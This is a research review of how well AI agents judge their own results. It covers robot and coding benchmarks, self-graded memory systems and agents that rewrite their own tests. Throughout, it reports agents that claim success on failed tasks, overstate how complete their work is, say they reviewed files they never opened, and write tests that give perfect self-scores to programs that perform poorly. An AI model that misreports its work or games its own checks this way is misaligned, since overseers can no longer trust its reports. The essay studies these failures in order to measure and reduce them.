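In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as hanging a mug on a rack or stacking three bowls. The agents controlled the robot through code and looked at the results through cameras. They could end an attempt with a report that included a yes-or-no claim of success. A hidden program then checked the physical outcome, and the agent did not see the result of that check. The researchers tested nine set-ups, each combining a model with a *harness* (another word for scaffold), and ran 75 attempts with each.

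| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5 in the reference harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Failures reported as successes | 3 (15.0%) | 13 (34.2%) | 11 (26.8%) |
| Failures reported as failures | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failures with no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Share of success claims that were false | 5% | 27% | 27% |

The percentages in the second row understate leniency, because many failed attempts hit a time or action limit before the agent could make a claim. Among failures with a claim, Astra called 3 of 17 a success (18%). Opus 5 did so for 13 of 27 in one harness and 11 of 23 in the other, or 48% in both. It therefore looks less lenient in Claude Code only because it ran out of time there more often.

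Nearly all the mistakes were in the agents' favour. Across all nine set-ups, agents reported 74 failures as successes and only two successes as failures.

If a reflective agent stored its own claims as outcome labels, those labels would have the error rates in the last row. Astra's rate is lower because it failed less often, which gave it fewer chances to make a false claim, and because it recognised a larger share of its failures. If Astra had missed 48% of the 17 failures on which it made a claim, as Opus did, about 13% of its success claims would have been false instead of 5%. Three false claims are too few for a precise estimate, and Astra ran only in Codex CLI, so the harness may partly explain its lower rate.

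Seeing what happened is an obvious difficulty for robots but not for coding agents. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EmbodiedMonitor* with eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes and offices. The agents received a picture and a written list of visible objects, and reported which of the task's requirements they had met. The simulator sometimes made an action fail without an error message, or undid earlier work, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding.

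All eight models overestimated how much they had completed, by 11 to 22 percentage points in the later stages of a task. Their judgements after finishing were more accurate than their forecasts before starting, but still too favourable. The calibration error after finishing ranged from 9% to 35% across models.

Many errors came from treating an action as evidence of its result. One agent had to eat some bread. When the simulator made it drop the bread, it concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten it, although the bread was visible on the floor and the agent's hunger hadn't changed. Another agent ate an aubergine and counted that towards eating bread, with 96% confidence. GPT-6 Luna had acted on the wrong object in 71% of the steps that it wrongly reported as progress. These agents had the evidence they needed but didn't check their conclusions against it.

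The confidence scores were more useful here than in the coding experiment. Scores given after the task separated correct reports from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86. This test is slightly different, because a report that correctly states that the task failed counts as correct, but a person could still use the scores to decide which reports to check first. Rescaling reduced the calibration error for all eight models, though only barely for Claude Haiku 5.5, which started with the lowest error.

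Newer Claude models may even underrate their results on some coding work. In a preliminary study for *AgentTime*, a paper mainly about how well agents judge and control their running time, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch and score the results. The true score was the percentage of hidden tests that the new program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that passed less than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5, also newer, usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

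The result for Opus 5 is less reassuring than it sounds because the model passed 96.8% of the tests on average, which left it almost no room to overrate itself. On two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%, it gave itself 86%. But when the task was to rebuild PHP, a large programming language, it and Sol both guessed about 70%, when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%. A model that always guessed around 80% would also underrate its good runs and overrate its bad ones, even if it couldn't tell them apart. The question also differed between the older and newer models, as the older pair gave a score at the end of the task, while the newer pair answered a follow-up question.

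The running-time experiments suggest that self-assessment is sometimes accurate because the record of the task contains the answer. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.6 Sol how long a finished task had taken, its answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After they removed timestamps and other clues from the record, the factor rose to 5.38. Hidden test results aren't in the record, so the model has to infer its score from much weaker evidence.

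Earlier results also suggest that self-knowledge does not automatically improve with ability. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would solve, although Claude models did improve. On longer coding tasks, reasoning models were no better at this than other models.

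Very small models do seem to be worse graders. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a strong model with downloadable weights, with two models of about nine billion parameters on command-line tasks. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on the easier of two benchmarks, while the small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38.

Suvarna and colleagues then gave all three models the same 32 attempts at each task, all by the small model Qwen3.5-9B, and had each model pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. Random choices would have succeeded 42% of the time and perfect choices 85%. Qwen's choices succeeded 54% of the time and GLM-5.2's 65%. On one task, only one of the 32 attempts had worked, but Qwen marked 31 as successes. If developers have a small model grade itself to save money, it may therefore lose much of what it could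 have learned from repeated attempts.

### What false success reports look like

In ordinary software work, a false report of success often contains much that is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the misleading claims it found in such reports, or 69.3%, as overstating the task's success. The largest group, with 110 claims, exaggerated how complete the work was.

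In two cases, an agent did real work and had some true evidence of success, but the evidence didn't cover the whole request. In the first, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a shared repository and reported that it was done. But the request concerned a branch in a contributor's own copy of the repository, and that branch hadn't changed. In the second, the agent updated a form, built the program successfully and reported that all the changes were in place. But the page it was supposed to change had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still worked the old way.

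*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examined failures that users described. The most common form of misrepresentation was a false account of what the agent had done (679 cases, or 10.3%). One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. These figures come from complaints, so they don't measure how often agents misreport ordinary tasks.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) ran a more controlled test of whether agents read everything they are asked to read. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened that it had been asked to review, even though seeing a single line counted as opening the whole file. Skipping files is incomplete work, and it becomes a false report only if the agent claims to have reviewed them. Readers need the full trajectory to check which files the agent skipped, because the final report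 alone can't show this.

### Five possible causes

An agent might overrate its own results for at least five reasons. These can occur together, but they lead to different predictions and require different remedies.

| Explanation | What the model overrates | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| General optimism | Any attempt, including one that hasn't started | Ask for estimates before there is any output, and for other models' outputs |
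| Self-preference | Its own outputs, compared with similar ones by other models | Have two models grade both models' work without naming the author |
| Self-attribution bias | An output that the conversation presents as its own | Keep the output fixed and move it between the user's message and the model's |
| Sycophancy | Whatever the user seems to hope is true | Keep the output fixed and change only the user's apparent hopes |
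| Rewards for claiming success | Success itself, because such claims have paid off in training | Train two copies, and penalise false claims in only one |

**General optimism** is the best-supported explanation. Kaddour and colleagues found that models were overconfident by 35 to 77 points before any patch existed. Self-preference and self-attribution bias can't explain this, because both require an existing output to favour. Two other studies, by Barkan and colleagues and by Suvarna and colleagues, also found overconfidence before the work began, on other tasks and models.

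Models can also remain overconfident after learning their true results. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each of which paid a dollar if the model solved a coding task and cost a dollar if it failed. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, and told it the result after every contract it accepted. All the models continued to predict success more than half the time. Several, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned from these outcome labels to decline more contracts and earned much more as a result, but they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve.

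The cause of this optimism is unclear. Some of it may be poor checking, as with the agents that treated an empty hand as proof of a meal. It could also come from training data, because people mostly publish solutions that work, though none of these experiments tested that idea.

**Self-preference** has weaker support than a first look at the numbers suggests. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini grade both their own patches and each other's, using a sample of 25. These were the average estimates of success:

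| | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT as the grader | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini as the grader | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, a statistically significant difference that the researchers take as self-preference. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher than its own, by 19 points, so both graders preferred GPT's patches by similar amounts. GPT's patches may have been better, or merely more convincing. Over the full 100 tasks, GPT succeeded 35% of the time and Gemini 22%. The graders' average preference for their own work (+23 for GPT and −19 for Gemini) is only two points.

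The sample is too small to rule out self-preference in GPT, and the test didn't include Claude. But self-preference can't be the main cause of the overrating, because both models were overconfident about each other's patches too. Having a different model grade the patches would remove self-preference but leave most of the error.

**Self-attribution bias** depends on where the output appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for software issues and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. The models gave ratings in three arrangements: in a new conversation that opened with a user's message containing the patch, in reply to a follow-up request after writing the patch, or in the same response as the patch. The software's tests determined which patches were correct.

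| Where the model rated the patch | AUROC for its own patches |
|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 |
| Same response | 0.89 |

The ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones, which made the two harder to separate. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 when another model's patches appeared in the same positions, so the layout of the conversation wasn't enough to cause this. The model seems to have responded to something about having written the patches itself, though the experiment doesn't identify what.

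Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate the security risk of insecure patches, rather than their correctness. Each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the same model, another model or nobody. Removing the author's name from a patch is therefore unlikely to help much if the model still rates it in the conversation that produced it. Moving the patch to a new conversation is a better precaution and fairly easy to do.

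That precaution leaves most of the problem unsolved. The reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues saw each patch as another agent's work in a fresh context, yet their AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58, far below the 0.99 in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues. One likely reason is that the patches were harder to judge. Khullar and colleagues had models write each patch in a single pass, so some of the failures may have been easy to spot. The SWE-bench Pro patches came from agents that could explore the code and revise their work, so the bad ones probably looked more convincing. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is good evidence that the conversation affects the rating, but the 0.99 isn't a reliable guide to how well models grade code in general.

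Self-attribution may also help explain why two other results conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence as a task progressed in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, while the Claude Sonnet models tested by Barkan and colleagues became more overconfident. A separate copy watched the work in the first experiment, whereas the working agent rated its own progress after each step in the second. The experiments also used different models, prompts and tasks, which could instead explain the conflict.

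**Sycophancy** towards the user is harder to assess, because none of these experiments changed what the user seemed to hope for while keeping the work the same. Models give lower estimates when asked to find bugs, which is some indirect evidence that they try to give the user what they asked for. But the request also gives the model a different method, and the OpenLibrary reviewer found a real bug by following it.

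The self-attribution experiment is weak evidence for the opposite. Khullar and colleagues found lower ratings for a patch in the user's message than for one in the model's own, whereas a sycophantic model might rate the user's patch higher. The test is indirect because the user's message called it only a proposed patch and expressed no hope that it was right. A direct test would show the same model the same patch and vary one sentence, with one user saying they need it to work today and another saying they suspect it is broken.

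**Rewards for claiming success** could produce the same behaviour through training, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* describes. In reinforcement learning, an agent often receives a single reward at the end of an attempt, based on the final result or on a judgement of the whole attempt. If a convincing report earns that reward despite missing work, training reinforces the report as well as the work. Training may also fail to discourage false reports even if it never rewards one. If the practice tasks are so easy that the agent always does the work it reports, it never encounters a case in which it claims to have finished but hasn't.

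The paper offers this as a possible explanation but doesn't test it. Such rewards could explain the lopsided claims in *CodeActionBench*, but so could general optimism. They explain less about forecasts made before a task, when there is no finished work to misreport, unless the habit of expecting success spreads from reports to forecasts. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need access to training, so they could reward two copies of a model for the same tasks and check only one copy's reports against the record of its work.

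## What happens when self-assigned verdicts are stored in memory?

Agents can improve by using memories they graded themselves, even when many of the grades are wrong. But when an agent grades a mistake as correct, the stored mistake can lead to new ones, which the agent may also approve and store. The damage depends mostly on how well the grader separates right results from wrong ones. It also depends on what the memory contains, because a wrong grade can do less harm when the memory holds general advice than when it holds a wrong answer.

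### How ReasoningBank learns without true labels

The best case for self-grading is ReasoningBank, the memory system for web and coding agents. Ouyang and colleagues designed it for an agent that receives tasks one at a time and never finds out whether it really succeeded. The memory starts empty, and every task goes through the same loop:

1. The system converts the new task's wording into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the past task with the most similar list, and adds the lessons from that task to the agent's prompt. The prompt tells the agent to discuss whether each lesson is worth using before it acts.
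2. After the attempt, the same underlying model acts as judge. For a web task, it reads the request, the agent's actions, the final state of the page and the agent's reply, then labels the attempt a success or a failure.
3. The model writes up to three lessons. If the label is "success", its instructions are to explain why the attempt worked. If the label is "failure", it has to explain what went wrong and how to prevent it. Either way, the lessons should be general and not tied to one website or request.
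4. The system adds the lessons to the memory. It doesn't merge or delete anything.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. They used 684 of its tasks. These were the success rates:

| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% | 8.3 |
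| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% | 7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% | 4.6 |

The model wrote its lessons based on its own verdicts, but these scores came from the benchmark's checks, so a lenient judge couldn't have produced the gains just by approving bad work. The agents also needed fewer steps, and the text they processed per task rose by only about 4% in the comparison that measured it.

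The gains also appeared on software tasks and with weaker models. On the software issues in SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 54.0% to 57.4%. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model, rose from 17.1% to 24.1%.

Self-graded memory doesn't always help this much. Ouyang and colleagues also tested Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step routines from attempts the judge marked successful. It used the same retrieval method as ReasoningBank, but its gains were smaller, and with Claude it did slightly worse than no memory (40.8% versus 41.7%).

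One likely reason for the difference is that ReasoningBank also learns from failures. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from supposed successes alone and 49.7% when lessons from supposed failures were added. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%. There were only 187 shopping tasks, so these differences are about six and four tasks, respectively.

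### How accurate does the judge have to be?

On the shopping tasks, the verdicts of ReasoningBank's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the benchmark's labels only 72.7% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the benchmark's labels, because *AgentRewardBench* (2025) reports that the rule-based checks in common web benchmarks tend to miss real successes. It also compared 12 LLM judges on 1,302 expert-reviewed web-agent trajectories from five benchmarks. No judge did best on all five, so a judge's accuracy on one set of websites is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

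To see how much these mistakes matter, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the judge with the benchmark's true labels and flipped some of them at random, such as one in ten to simulate 90% accuracy. They tested accuracies from 100% down to 50%, which is no better than chance. The agent did best with perfect labels, but its success rates were similar at accuracies from 70% to 90%. Jun Yan and Chen-Yu Lee, who co-wrote the paper, cited this robustness in an April 2026 post for Google when they wrote that self-judgement "does not need to be perfectly accurate".

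ReasoningBank's design probably explains much of this tolerance. The label determines which instructions the model follows when it writes the lessons, not whether an attempt enters the memory. If an agent finds the right product by filtering a category but the judge labels the attempt a failure, the model may write an unnecessary warning, but it may still recommend filtering first. Because the lessons have to be general, the memory is also less likely to pass on a specific wrong answer.

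An important weakness of the test is that real judges don't make mistakes at random. In one of the paper's examples, an agent without memory had to find the date of a customer's first purchase, but it looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the wrong date. With ReasoningBank, a stored lesson led the agent to the full order history, where it found the right date.

Suppose the judge had shared the first agent's mistake and approved the answer. The model would have written a lesson recommending the table of recent orders, and the agent would have retrieved it for later questions about old purchases. If the agent then made the same mistake on those questions, the judge would probably have approved it again. Random flips don't create this pattern, because a wrong label on one question doesn't make a wrong label on a similar question more likely. The experiment supports the claim that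 ReasoningBank tolerates random errors, but it didn't test errors that the agent and judge share.

### Which mistakes get good grades?

To describe shared errors more precisely, let *r* be the grade a model gives its own result and *U* the ground truth, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The *self-grade bias* is

b = r − U.

Let r be the model's grade (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and U the true outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The grading error, r − U, is 1 if the model approves a wrong result, −1 if it rejects a right one and 0 if the grade is correct. Leniency is the probability that r = 1 when U = 0.

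A 2026 experiment measured how lenient a model's grades of its own answers were in stored memories of factual questions. Each memory contained a question, the model's answer and the grade the model gave itself without seeing the correct answer. The researchers later compared these grades with the correct answers.

| Model | Share of its wrong answers that it approved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
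| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 26–35% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 49–58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 36–47% |

These figures show that a model from either company could approve a large share of its own mistakes. They can't be used to rank the models as graders, because the method for establishing the true answers differed slightly between models.

The share of approved memories that are wrong can be much higher than the leniency. In one collection of 300 memories from Claude Haiku 4.5, the model approved 144 answers, and only 15 of them were correct. The questions were evidently so hard that there were few right answers to approve. The model approved 129 of at most 285 wrong answers, so its leniency on this collection was at least 45%. The 31% in the table therefore doesn't apply to every collection.

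### How does a wrong grade spread?

An inflated grade can affect later attempts by making the agent retrieve the memory more often or trust it more.

A higher score makes a memory more likely to be retrieved only if the system favours high scores. Suppose the system picks each memory with probability proportional to a weight e^(Q/T), where *Q* is the stored score and a lower *T* means a stronger preference for high scores. If a wrong memory's score rises from 0 to *b*, its weight is multiplied by e^(b/T).

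For example, suppose a memory has equal numbers of right and wrong entries, and T = 0.5. If right entries score 1 and wrong entries score 0, the system would pick a wrong entry about 12% of the time. If every wrong entry also scored 1, that would rise to 50%. The experiment on factual questions showed some sign of this effect when entries were ranked by score, because the wrong entries with the most inflated scores tended to be reused most.

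A wrong grade can do damage by making the agent trust a memory too much, even if the system ignores grades when it searches. Many agents retrieve whichever past tasks are most similar to the new one, so a wrong grade doesn't change what they find. But if the prompt also shows the grade, the agent may copy a method marked "correct" that it would have avoided if it were marked "failed". When grades affect both the search and the agent's trust, the two effects multiply.

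### Can wrong memories produce more wrong memories?

A simple model shows how the errors can build on each other. Let *p* be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, where "trusted" means that the agent graded them as correct. The agent's error rate on a new task is

e = e₀ + κp.

Here e₀ is the error rate when all the trusted memories are right, and κ (kappa) measures how much harm wrong memories do to the agent. If κ is 0, they do none. The error rate can't go above 1.

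Next, the agent grades its new result. Let ℓ be the leniency and *s* the *sensitivity*, the probability that the agent approves a right result. Out of all new attempts, a share eℓ are wrong and approved, while a share (1 − e)s are right and approved. The wrong share of newly trusted memories is therefore

eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

If this is higher than *p*, the new entries make the memory worse, and if it is lower they make it better. The memory settles where the two are equal:

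p = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

Because *e* depends on *p*, the memory affects the errors and the errors affect the memory. Here is an illustration with made-up but plausible values. Let e₀ = 0.45, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.4 and s = 0.9. If the memory had no effect on new errors, 27% of the trusted memories would be wrong, because

0.45 × 0.4 / (0.45 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.9) ≈ 0.27.

But when 27% of its trusted memories are wrong, the agent fails about 55% of its tasks, up from 45%. At that failure rate, 35% of the new trusted memories are wrong. Putting 35% back into the formula gives 38%, and repeating the calculation brings the wrong share to about 40%, at which point the agent fails 60% of its tasks.

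Changing only the leniency in this illustration makes a large difference:

| Leniency | Wrong share without feedback | Wrong share with feedback | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 20% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 73% | 73% |

In the last row, the grader approves right and wrong results equally often. Its grades carry no information, so the trusted memories are wrong as often as the agent is. With zero leniency, no wrong memories would become trusted, no matter how easily the agent would have followed them.

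The feedback increases the share of trusted memories that are wrong, but this share normally levels off before all of them are. In this model, every trusted memory can end up wrong only if e₀ + κ reaches 1, meaning that an agent with only wrong memories would fail every task. In the illustration, e₀ + κ is 0.83.

### What happened on database queries

The researchers then measured these quantities for a working agent on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions about real databases. The agent had to turn each question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. For each question, it retrieved the four most similar past episodes, made a plan, wrote a query and graded the result. It then stored the episode regardless of the grade. Grades didn't affect which episodes were retrieved, but the agent could see them, so inflated grades could do harm only by making it trust past episodes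 too much.

The agent got 32% of questions wrong when none of the four memories was a wrong one marked as correct, and 61% wrong when all four were. A straight line fitted to all the results gave κ = 0.38, but it slightly overestimates the error rate when all four memories are mislabeled this way. The grader approved 90% of right queries and 76% of wrong ones.

| Quantity on BIRD | Value |
|---|---|
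| Error rate with clean memories, e₀ | 0.32 |
| Harm from wrong memories, κ | 0.38 |
| Leniency, ℓ | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity, s | 0.90 |
| Predicted wrong share without feedback | 28% |
| Predicted wrong share with feedback | 45% |
| Observed wrong share | 42% |

The model's prediction with feedback is close to the observed share, but this is weaker evidence for compounding than it seems. The same agent without any memory got 47.6% of the questions wrong. With the same leniency and sensitivity, about 43% of its approved answers would have been wrong, though memory could not have caused those errors. The 28% figure describes an agent whose memories are always clean, which is a much higher standard than having no memory.

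κ also may not measure cause and effect. Similar questions can share a difficulty, such as a confusing database, that makes the agent fail on both the old question and the new one. The agent would then appear to be following bad memories when the shared difficulty caused both failures. The researchers checked this by separating simple, moderate and challenging questions, and κ stayed between 0.32 and 0.40 in all three groups. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, but questions at the same level can still use different databases, so a confusing database could still cause both failures.

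Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed only the grades. Lowering the grades of memories with visible faults, such as queries that crashed, raised the agent's accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%, so at least some of the inflated grades must have been causing wrong answers.

### Why the memory still helped

Even with the inflated grades, the BIRD agent did slightly better with its memory than without it (54.0% against 52.4%). Inflation seems to have reduced the benefit of memory but not eliminated it. The difference in scores is only about 25 questions and comes from two runs, so chance could explain some or all of it.

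The measured values suggest why the gain was so small. Memory helps as long as e₀ + κp is below the error rate without memory, which was 47.6%. With e₀ = 0.32 and κ = 0.38, this holds until about 41% of the retrieved memories are wrong ones marked as correct. On average, 34% were. The agent was therefore still getting more help than harm from its past episodes, but not by much. (The 34% is lower than the 42% in the table because the agent also retrieved some memories that it had marked as wrong.)

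ReasoningBank's gains were several times larger, probably in part because its grader was better. If about half of the shopping attempts succeeded, as they did in the main experiment, a grader with 72.7% accuracy would have approved right results about 45 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The BIRD grader approved right queries only 14 points more often than wrong ones. It was right about 60% of the time, while approving every query would have been right 54% of the time. Its accuracy was also below the 70% to 90% range across which Ouyang and colleagues found similar results.

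The systems also use their memories differently. The BIRD agent sees past episodes with their grades, so it can copy a wrong query that was marked correct. ReasoningBank gives the agent general advice, usually from one past task. When Ouyang and colleagues retrieved four past tasks instead of one, success on the shopping tasks fell from 49.7% to 44.4%, though this was still above the 39.0% without memory. They suggest that extra memories bring in conflicts or noise, which could include lessons based on wrong labels. The benchmarks and the models' starting abilities also differ, so we can't tell how much of the difference in gains comes from the grades.

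### When does "looks right" mean "is right"?

A self-assigned grade is useful when a wrong result leaves evidence the grader can check. If the task is to open a certain web page, the final state shows whether the agent got there. If a database query crashes, the grader can see the error message. In these cases, sensitivity can be high while leniency stays low.

A query that runs and returns a neat table is much harder to grade, because the table would look just as neat if the query had joined the wrong tables or left out some rows. Grading an answer to an obscure factual question from memory is harder still, because the model can check the answer only against the knowledge that produced it. Gemini's 72.7% accuracy on shopping tasks may average easy and hard cases, since some tasks require a page to be in a certain state and others require information that the agent could have gathered incompletely.

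Visible evidence doesn't guarantee a correct grade, though. The agents in simulated homes could see bread on the floor and still reported having eaten it. The grader has to look for the evidence and give it more weight than the agent's account.

These differences matter more for memory than for a single answer, because a wrong grade stored in memory can affect every similar task that follows. The agent also tends to retrieve the memory in the situations where it could most easily repeat the original mistake.

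### Do the errors fade as the memory grows?

More experience doesn't automatically correct errors in an agent's memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes tests with AgentDriver, an agent that plans driving manoeuvres. The tests compared each version of its memory with an error-free copy, in which the correct trajectory replaced the agent's own. When the agent stored everything, or used a coarse check to decide what to store, it performed worse than with the error-free copy, and the gap widened as it gained experience.

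With a strict check, the agent started more slowly because it had fewer memories, but it gradually caught up with the error-free version and passed it after about 2,000 runs. The coarse check let the agent learn faster at first but also led to errors that continued to affect it later.

In some conditions, a memory can move towards being almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied models that answered questions from a set of stored records and added each answer as a new record, without removing any. This is the extreme case in which every result counts as a success, because there was no grader to reject answers.

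Each of the experiment's 220 runs began with 90% of the records false. In 173 runs the store ended up mostly false, and in 39 the models' true answers gradually outnumbered the false ones. The other eight ended in between. An average would therefore describe hardly any of these stores, and a developer who saw one agent's memory recover couldn't assume that the next one's would.

The BIRD model assumes that every extra wrong memory does the same amount of harm, and it predicts that the memory settles at a single level of error. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, models were more likely to copy a false record when they retrieved more false records together, so an early majority could reinforce itself. Which way the memory would go was usually clear within the first few steps.

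Prior knowledge gives a model some protection against false records. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 real facts. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% for those they knew best. However, greater general ability wasn't enough to prevent mostly false stores. Among the leading models they tested, 85% of runs ended with one, including all 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

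Checking new records for agreement with the model's other answers raised the share of false records. When most stored records are false, a true answer contradicts them, so the check rejects it. With this check, the share of false records reached 99.3% for every model. Marking where each record came from helped only if the marks were related to whether the records were true. A self-assigned grade is a mark of this kind, and lenient grading weakens its relation to the truth.

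Adding verified records early did help. When the number of verified records was fixed, their timing mattered more than their proportion in the store. But the experiments were deliberately simple, and the results depended heavily on how the models retrieved records. Chen and colleagues picked records at random in most of their tests, and switching to a search by similarity changed the share of stores that were mostly false by 50 percentage points. The exact rates shouldn't be assumed to hold for ReasoningBank or the BIRD agent, which both search by similarity.

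### Can someone just delete the bad memory?

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence, because the mistake may already have been repeated in newer lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this *reproduction* and distinguishes it from *propagation*, in which a stored mistake affects what the agent does.

In the shopping example, the first bad lesson might be to look for old purchases in the table of recent orders. An agent follows it on a question about last year's spending, gets a total that is too low and approves the answer. The model then writes a second lesson about adding up the amounts in that table. Deleting the first lesson doesn't remove the second, which doesn't mention the question about first purchases that started the problem.

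A system that stores only trajectories and writes new lessons from them each time avoids copying old lessons directly. But *More Memory, Worse Agents* notes that errors can still return through the trajectories, because an earlier lesson influenced what the agent did in them. To remove the mistake completely, a developer would need to find the attempts that used the bad lesson, then recheck their results and any lessons drawn from them. ReasoningBank stores each task's original trajectory beside its lessons, which would make this search easier, but the developer would still need a better source of verdicts than the judge that approved the mistake.

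## What happens when an agent writes the tests that approve its own changes?

An agent that writes its own tests can get almost perfect scores on them while its real performance is poor or getting worse. This matters most for agents that rewrite their own programs. An agent may ignore a bad lesson in its memory, but once it accepts a bad change to its program, it runs that program every time.

In the main experiment on this problem, checking each change against a small set of hidden trials prevented most of the damage. But some of the benefit came from keeping the old version whenever a new one failed a check, and the experiment had too few runs to show exactly how much.

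### Ten rounds of rewriting a game player

Guo and colleagues took their set-up from a 2026 essay by Weng, *Learning Beyond Gradients*. In that set-up, a coding agent improves a program by reading its failures, editing the code and adding tests, without training a neural network. Guo and colleagues had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and some initial tests, then went through ten rounds:

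1. The model reads the current program, its tests and the earlier test results.
2. It submits new versions of both the program and the tests.
3. The new tests run on the new program and produce a self-score from 0 to 1.
4. A hidden evaluation plays the game and records the program's real score. The agent never sees this score, and it has no effect on later rounds.

With no protection, the new program and tests then replace the old ones. The final program plays 30 hidden games under conditions slightly different from those the agent could observe. For example, the game may repeat the program's previous move instead of making the new one.

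In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final self-score was at least 0.70. But 15 of the final programs scored below random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in every game:

| Game | Random play | GPT-5.5's final program | Its self-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 271.8 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
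| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 879.0 | 1.00 |

The figure of 15 makes some of these programs sound worse than they were. Six of them played Pong and lost every point, but random play does almost as badly. Of the other nine, five scored nothing in games where random play earns some points.

The self-score also doesn't estimate the game score. If the tests check only that a program runs and chooses legal moves, a program that plays badly can pass them all. Because the hidden games used different conditions, a program could also fail in them even if it played well in practice. In either case, the self-score isn't a safe reason to keep a change.

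### Never finding a good program, or losing one

Some agents never found a good program. In Pong, six of the seven models finished with the lowest possible score. Other agents found a good program and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, rose to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its self-score stayed close to 1.

The tests can miss such a loss because the agent rewrites them along with the program. If it wrongly decides that the paddle should move to where the ball is now instead of where the ball will land, it may write a test that checks for that movement. The unit tests that Reflexion's model wrote for its own code could fail in the same way, but here the agent can also delete older tests that would have caught the mistake.

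Better checks can stop an agent from losing a good program, but the agent still has to find one. When Guo and colleagues added hidden checks to Pong, two of the four models they tested still lost every point.

### How much can a gate learn from the agent's own evidence?

An *acceptance gate* is the check that decides whether a system keeps a proposed change. It wrongly rejects a harmless change with probability α and wrongly accepts a harmful one with probability β.

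A gate that uses only what the agent can observe is limited by how much those observations differ between the two cases. Let P₊ be the probabilities of everything the agent might observe after a harmless change, and P₋ the same after a harmful one. The *total variation distance*, TV(P₊, P₋), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ give to the same event. It is 0 if the two cases look identical and 1 if the agent can always tell them apart. Guo and colleagues show that

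α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

The gate accepts a harmless change with probability 1 − α and a harmful one with probability β. The difference, 1 − α − β, can't be more than the largest difference in any event's probability between harmless and harmful changes. Rearranging gives the bound.

For example, suppose the agent can observe only whether its tests pass, and they pass after 95% of harmless changes and 85% of harmful ones. The distance is 0.10, so the two error rates must add up to at least 90%. Accepting every change that passes reaches this minimum, because it rejects 5% of harmless changes and accepts 85% of harmful ones. No rule can get both error rates below 45%. The agent that graded its own database queries on BIRD was in a similar position, with error rates that added up to 86%.

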